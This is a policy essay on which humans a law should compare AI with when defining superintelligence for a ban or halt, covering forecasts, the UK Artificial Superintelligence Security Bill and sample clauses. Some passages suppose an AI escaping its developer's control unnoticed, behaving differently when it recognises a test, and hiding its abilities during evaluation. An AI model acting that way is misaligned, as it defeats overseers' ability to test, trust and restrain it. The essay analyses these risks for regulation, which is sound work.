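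The bell-curve model gave the opposite result because it assumed an AI that was equally good at everything. The more an AI's ability varies between domains, the more the date it meets a clause depends on its worst domains, and therefore on how many domains it can fail and still meet the clause.

The choice of comparison class matters least in domain J, where AI is still worse than the all-rounder for sixteen years after passing that person in domain A. Neither standard is met there during that time. Long-term memory, GPT-5's weakest ability, could be a real example, because a system that retains nothing from yesterday's work may be worse than a new trainee at some jobs. Once developers fix such a basic fault, the system may pass the trainee and, soon afterwards, the best specialist.

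The share of domains required would matter even more if AI moved faster from beating the best all-rounder to beating the best specialists. If every delay in the example were half as long and the all-rounder dates stayed the same, AI would beat the best specialists in most domains in 2026 and in every domain in 2039. The gap between meeting the all-rounder and specialist standards for most domains would shrink from four years to two, but the gap between beating the specialists in most domains and in every domain would grow from twelve years to thirteen.

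The example lets one all-rounder stand for everybody, a simplification that a drafter should not copy. In 2029 the AI beats that person in nine domains. But the best specialist in domain H still beats the AI there, and probably in domain J too, as most people do, so the AI beats that specialist in only eight. A clause with the words "every human" would therefore be triggered later than 2029. If it requires the AI to beat every human in every domain, it is equivalent to the specialist standard and would be triggered in 2040.

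### What forecasters expect

Nobody seems to publish regular forecasts for the all-rounder standard. The closest equivalent to the specialist standard is the AI Futures Project's "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives forecasts from January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of such an AI by December 2030, and Eli Lifland saw a 50% chance by January 2035.

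In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. A commenter asked whether this meant an even chance that, by July 2029, AI could design and program a robot that wins a university robotics competition, and the reply was "Yes." In August, the project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, and clarified that they assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing them down.

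Kokotajlo and Lifland get these dates by estimating when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, how soon it would then take over the rest of AI research, and how quickly that would improve its other abilities. They don't follow AI's progress in law, chemistry and other fields one at a time.

The simplest version of the programming estimate uses the factor by which AI speeds up human programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's median guess was that this factor is now 2, that the factor minus 1 doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers once the factor reaches 20. The factor minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

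log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028. The result isn't very sensitive to the starting point. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only about a year.

The step from AI research to other fields is much less certain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". This uncertainty matters for the specialist standard because, to meet it, AI must also rival the best tax lawyers and literary translators.

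The project counts an AI as superintelligent only if it has a large lead over the best humans, but such an AI could follow soon after top-expert-dominating AI. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from replacing programmers to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The experts' median chance that it happens before 2100 was 80%. A forecaster who held both of those expert views would give it only a 40%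 chance by 2050, so their median date without that assumption would be later.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed earlier dates, August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both questions use a fixed set of tests instead of comparing AI with the best humans. The stricter one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which no comparison of cognitive work would include.

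| Forecast | What the AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
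| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The experts' date is about 17 years after Lifland's and 21 after Kokotajlo's. The institute's definition is easier to meet in one respect, because a tenth of the professionals in each field may still be better than the AI. In a profession of a million people where skill follows a bell curve, that lowers the required skill by about 3.5 standard deviations. But the definition is harder to meet in another respect, because it requires success in "every" occupation, whereas "virtually all" allows a few failures. A single difficult occupation, such as diplomacy, could therefore delay the date for decades.

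The word "every" could therefore explain the whole gap, as domain J shows. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves at the last few occupations. If Lifland is right that superintelligence will probably follow within three years of AI replacing programmers, AI would master those occupations quickly, and the institute's definition would move his date by only a few years. If progress is slower, the definition could account for ten years or more. A reasonable guess is that it explains less than half of the gap, because nothing in the experts' forecasts suggests that they expect AI to match top experts at virtually everything by 2033 and then stop improving at a few remaining occupations.

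Different assumptions may explain part of the remaining gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project now leaves out political delays, whereas a forecast of when AI will actually arrive has to allow for wars, regulation and companies pausing their own training.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition, but their dates are still four years apart. A reply from the AI Futures Project attributes much of their disagreement about programming to intuition, because the progress of coding agents feels faster to Kokotajlo. Their dates also change a lot. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2030 nine months later, and about mid-2029 three months after that.

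Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. Everyone was forecasting results on the same tests, so different definitions of AGI cannot explain this difference. Forecasters also disagree about what high scores would mean. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

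Differences between forecasts can also come from how a definition is worded more than from what it requires. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI depended on the definition. It was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do the same for every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The respondents put the easier milestone 69 years later, which suggests that they were reacting to the wording.

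An official whose clause matches none of these forecasts can still use them to set limits on when its standard is likely to be met. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks also matches them in most domains. Lifland's forecast therefore implies at least an even chance that the specialist standard, relaxed to "most" domains, is met by mid-2033, and Kokotajlo's implies the same by mid-2029. The institute's forecast sets no such limit for the specialist standard, because an AI could beat 90% of chemists and still be far worse than the best one. It does set one for the all-rounder standard, even if the test is whole jobs, because nobody is among the top tenth of professionals in more than a few occupations.

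## Choosing the comparison for a ban or a halt

The drafter of a clause can choose the comparison, but an official who applies the clause has to follow its wording. A good trigger takes effect before a system becomes dangerous, excludes systems that nobody meant to ban, and depends on something an official can check.

A comparison with humans is an indirect way to find dangerous systems, because a system can be better than people without being dangerous, or dangerous without being better than them in most domains. For example, three hypothetical systems could be compared with humans in 300 domains. The assistant is as good as a competent practitioner in all 300 and the best in none. The intruder breaks into computer networks better than anyone alive but is a beginner at everything else. The polymath beats the best specialist in 200 domains. Most people who want a ban would want it to stop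 the intruder and the polymath but allow the assistant.

| Trigger | Assistant | Intruder | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the best specialist in most domains | No | No | Yes |
| Beats each individual in most domains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beats the best teams in most domains | No | No | Perhaps |
| Can overpower the authorities | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably |
| What the ban should do | Spare it | Stop it | Stop it |

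A ban or halt triggered by outperforming humans across most domains would miss an AI that can break into computer systems but lacks that breadth, whichever humans the drafter chooses for the comparison. A trigger based on an AI's power to defeat the authorities comes closest to the desired result, but nobody can test for that power directly.

### The best specialist in each field

The specialist standard fits the usual meaning of "superintelligence". Many definitions, from Bostrom's in 1998 to the Statement on Superintelligence, compare AI with the best humans or with all of them, so voters who hear that a government has banned superintelligence will probably imagine something similar. The standard also excludes today's models, which still trail the best professionals at most work. When a system does meet it, developers will find the result hard to dispute, because in most fields nobody will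 be able to do better than the system.

Its main weakness is that it may take effect too late, because an AI can do great harm without being better than the best human. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could carry out a certain attack but hardly any of them want to. An AI no better than the least skilled of them would be far behind the best, but someone who ran 10,000 copies of it would raise the number of capable attackers from 1,000 to 11,000. The copies might also lack the scruples that stop most of those people.

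A developer can also avoid the trigger on purpose. If the clause requires the AI to win in every domain, a company can leave literary translation out of the training and never meet the definition, losing only a few customers. Requiring only "most" domains makes this harder, because with a list of 50 the AI would have to fall short in at least 25. But a model at the 99th percentile in those 25 fields would be an excellent product, and it would still be legal because it fell short of the best human in each.

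This is a reason to set the line below the best expert. If the line were at the 90th percentile of practising specialists, a developer who wanted to stay under it would have to sell a noticeably worse model. A lower line is also easier to check, because an evaluator can recruit people near the 90th percentile but may never find the best tax lawyer in the world, and it would trigger the ban or halt sooner. AI passed domain experts on technical test questions more than two years before it is projected to pass top performers, according to figures from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. The drawback is that a line low enough to give much warning may ban systems that thousands of people in each field still outperform.

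None of this covers the intruder. To cover it, a drafter can compare AI with experts only in the domains that cause concern. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act* describes a US bill that applies to systems that match or surpass human experts in sensitive areas, including cyber operations, biological and nuclear analysis, persuasion and self-improvement. The bill would require the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting these systems from theft and sabotage.

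Guidance is mild, so a definition that covers too much does little harm. A ban using the same list would be much more disruptive. AI has already out-persuaded debate champions and professional canvassers, so the ban could cover chatbots now on sale.

### The best all-rounder

The best argument for the all-rounder standard is that one system with many skills can do what otherwise takes a team. A plot that needs ten kinds of expertise usually needs about ten people. If each of them has a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody does is

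0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

so about two plots in three would leak. A single system with all ten skills removes that protection, and it needs only to be competent at each of them. This is a reason to doubt that the assistant is as harmless as it looks.

AI systems would also meet this standard early, which would give a government time to prepare. But the leading models almost certainly meet it already on exam questions across many professions, so a ban that measured performance with such questions would force companies to withdraw products that millions of people use.

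Breadth alone is also weak evidence of danger. A model that passes exams in 300 subjects but can't finish a week's work without help could advise the plotters but couldn't carry out the plot itself. Models that probably outscore everyone on such exams have been on sale since about the end of 2025. Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that AI agents have since breached government systems in Australia and the United States. But those agents presumably relied on their ability to hack and to act without supervision, and knowing tax law and organic chemistry would have made little difference.

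A drafter can keep the early warning and avoid most of the disruption to harmless systems by using the all-rounder standard to trigger a review instead of a ban. If 20 systems meet the standard and one of them is dangerous, a ban stops 19 harmless systems, while a 90-day review only delays them and gives evaluators a chance to find the dangerous one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed rules of this type on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Casar, the co-sponsor of the US ban, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". The two proposals are compatible, because a review can end in a ban. But the developer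 can continue if the review finds nothing, so the public's protection depends on the quality of the tests.

A review trigger also has to distinguish between systems. If every new leading model outscores every individual on exam questions, the authority will review them all, and it could select the same models more easily by measuring the computation used to train them. The all-rounder standard is more useful if evaluators test whole jobs done without supervision, because today's models probably don't yet meet the standard on such jobs.

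### Teams and institutions

If an AI system tried to escape its developer's control, the company's security staff, other companies, the police and the intelligence services would have to stop it. An AI might be better than any one security engineer and still be unable to get past 200 of them who share their logs and can cut the power. On this argument, a ban or halt based on a comparison with individuals would take effect too early, and the law should compare AI with the organisations that have to restrain it.

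British officials already talk about the problem this way. Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced a UK bill to ban superintelligence, told Parliament that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep such a system under control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control" it. That ability belongs to groups rather than to any single person, and it depends on how many people work on oversight, what tools they have and how well they cooperate.

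Measurement is the main difficulty. A comparison on the scale that Genewein and colleagues propose would need at least 10,000 experts for ten years. At £100,000 a year each, they would cost at least £10 billion for a single problem. Small teams are much cheaper. Epoch AI tested eight of them on hard mathematics in one competition, but a team of five students can't represent an army or a large company.

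A standard that requires AI to beat a team of humans is the last to trigger a ban or halt, because the team can include the best specialist. It would suit a drafter who thinks AI is safe until it can defeat human institutions, but they would need to be very confident that somebody would notice in time.

An authority could use a narrower version now, by testing whether a particular organisation can control a particular system. The developer's security staff would guard a copy of the company's network with their usual tools while the system tried to get out unnoticed. If it succeeded, the developer would not be allowed to deploy it. This test takes weeks instead of years and measures the skill that matters, but the system might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

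### The UK bill

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill leaves out human scores. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill Sobel introduced, though other details of the draft may have changed.

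This still compares the AI with humans, but as opponents. An AI can be worse than the army at everything the army does, from moving supplies to treating the wounded, and still be able to disable its communications. The second part of the Sanders–Casar ban and the treaty definition that Scher and colleagues drafted work similarly.

The five verbs differ greatly in strength. The definition would cover a system that could neutralise the armed forces, which would be a catastrophe. It would also cover one that only "circumvented" the intelligence services by helping foreign spies to avoid surveillance, if that seriously damaged national security.

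The definition also doesn't require the AI to act on its own. A hacking program that a hostile state directs at every step could qualify. Sobel had proposed a narrower definition in an earlier amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "and" seems to mean that a system must be able to do all three.

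#### Powers over precursors

The draft would have most of its practical effect through its rules on "precursors", which would apply long before anyone built a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would make the detailed regulations.

| Precursor | What the draft lists | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and for what |
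| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Doing it intentionally is a crime |

For the skills, the draft compares the AI with its own earlier performance and sets no human threshold. It restricts any "material" improvement, which it defines as one that a person with relevant expertise would consider a meaningful increase. A model that goes from solving 2% of hacking problems to 10% has improved meaningfully, although any professional could still beat it.

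This could make the draft stricter than the all-rounder standard. Work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as work to facilitate superintelligence, and an individual who does it intentionally faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court must normally order the model destroyed.

A security firm that trains an AI to find holes in its clients' networks is improving a skill that attackers also need. The firm would appear to commit the offence, and the draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. The firm could argue that the improvement wasn't "material", because the draft defines that word only for the section on precautions. A court would have to decide whether the same definition applies to the offence.

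Another power is closer to a halt trigger. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. Nobody would have to show that the system is superintelligent or better than any human. The order must be necessary and proportionate, but the developer need not have broken any rule. Each order lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons before renewing it.

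#### The government's objection and the second reading

The government does not support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that it does not consider the bill the right approach, and that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, writes that the government had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. The government is objecting to a general ban, not specifically to the bill's definition.

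Burnham took a stronger position on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports his call for an international agreement that humans must always retain control of AI. His four proposed guardrails cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but none sets a level of ability at which developers must stop.

Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first general debate, for 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day, and MPs seldom get that far. Once the time for debate has run out, any MP can block a bill by calling "Object". MPs stopped several this way in July 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records.

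Sobel's bill therefore probably got no debate. Davies's article also suggests this, because it describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. In any case, private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

#### Is the power to defeat a state testable?

A definition like this has advantages. It refers to the danger itself, so a developer can't escape it by leaving the model bad at something unrelated, such as translating poetry. It could also cover the intruder. Applying it doesn't require finding the best chemist or persuading a thousand people to sit an exam.

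But no inspector can let an AI attack the army to see who wins. Evaluators would have to use simulations and tests of separate skills, and a system that fails them may still be dangerous. If a system succeeds in 3% of its attempts, the chance that it fails 100 trials in a row is

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048

or about one in twenty. An unlucky inspector would see no successes and might approve it. Over its next 100 attempts, the same system would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that hides its abilities during tests would be harder still to catch.

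The result also depends on how strong the authorities are. If the army closed its cyber unit, a legal model could then count as a superintelligence even though nobody had changed it.

Inspectors would probably use human comparisons anyway. The draft lets the Home Secretary prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence that a skill has improved. A natural way to describe a dangerous level of hacking is by who can reach it, such as a professional team. The regulations, rather than the definition, would then set the comparison class. That could be an improvement, because a minister can change regulations faster than Parliament can change a law, but developers would face severe penalties under a standard that few people had debated.

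The idea suits the emergency power better than the ban, because a minister who has to prevent harm can reasonably act on an uncertain estimate of danger for six months, while a jury that may send someone to prison for life needs a clearer line. Some of the inspection powers would help under any comparison class. Inspectors could test a system without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass or fail the tests.

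### Illustrative clauses

TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, so these choices may soon matter in the United States. A drafter would also have to specify who decides whether a system counts as superintelligent. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and the industry may put pressure on a minister, so the clauses below give the decision to an independent body, the Authority. The clauses are illustrations that assume a schedule to the law lists the domains, and a real law would need definitions, penalties and rules of procedure.

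#### Illustration: a ban using the specialist standard

> No person may develop or deploy an AI system that performs at least as well as the best human specialist in more than half of the domains in the Schedule. The best specialist may be a different person in each domain. The Authority decides whether a system meets this condition after comparing it with leading specialists on complete pieces of work.

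A drafter who fears that this would fire too late can replace "the best human specialist" with "90% of practising specialists".

#### Illustration: a review using the all-rounder standard

> A developer must notify the Authority and wait 90 days before deploying an AI system that, compared with any one person, does better in more than half of the domains in the Schedule. The Authority decides whether a system meets this condition by testing it on whole jobs done without supervision. It may estimate the results the most capable individual could achieve.

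The words "any one person" come before the share of domains, which makes this the head-to-head version. The Authority may use an estimate because it can't test everybody.

#### Illustration: a review followed by a halt

> (1) If the Authority finds that an AI system, whichever person it is compared with, does better than that person in more than half of the domains in the Schedule, the developer must not use the system to build a successor for 90 days, while the Authority tests it. (2) If the Authority finds at any time that a system does at least as well as 99% of practising specialists in each of more than half of the domains in the Schedule, or in any one domain that the Schedule marks as dangerous, the developer must stop training and deploying the system until the Authority permits it.

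The Sanders–Casar bill also has a temporary and a permanent part, but its pause depends on a computing threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Here, both stages depend on what the system can do.

The halt applies "at any time" because a system like the intruder would never trigger the review. Choosing the dangerous domains needs as much care as choosing the humans for comparison. If the Schedule marked persuasion as dangerous, for example, the halt could apply to some existing models as soon as the law came into force.
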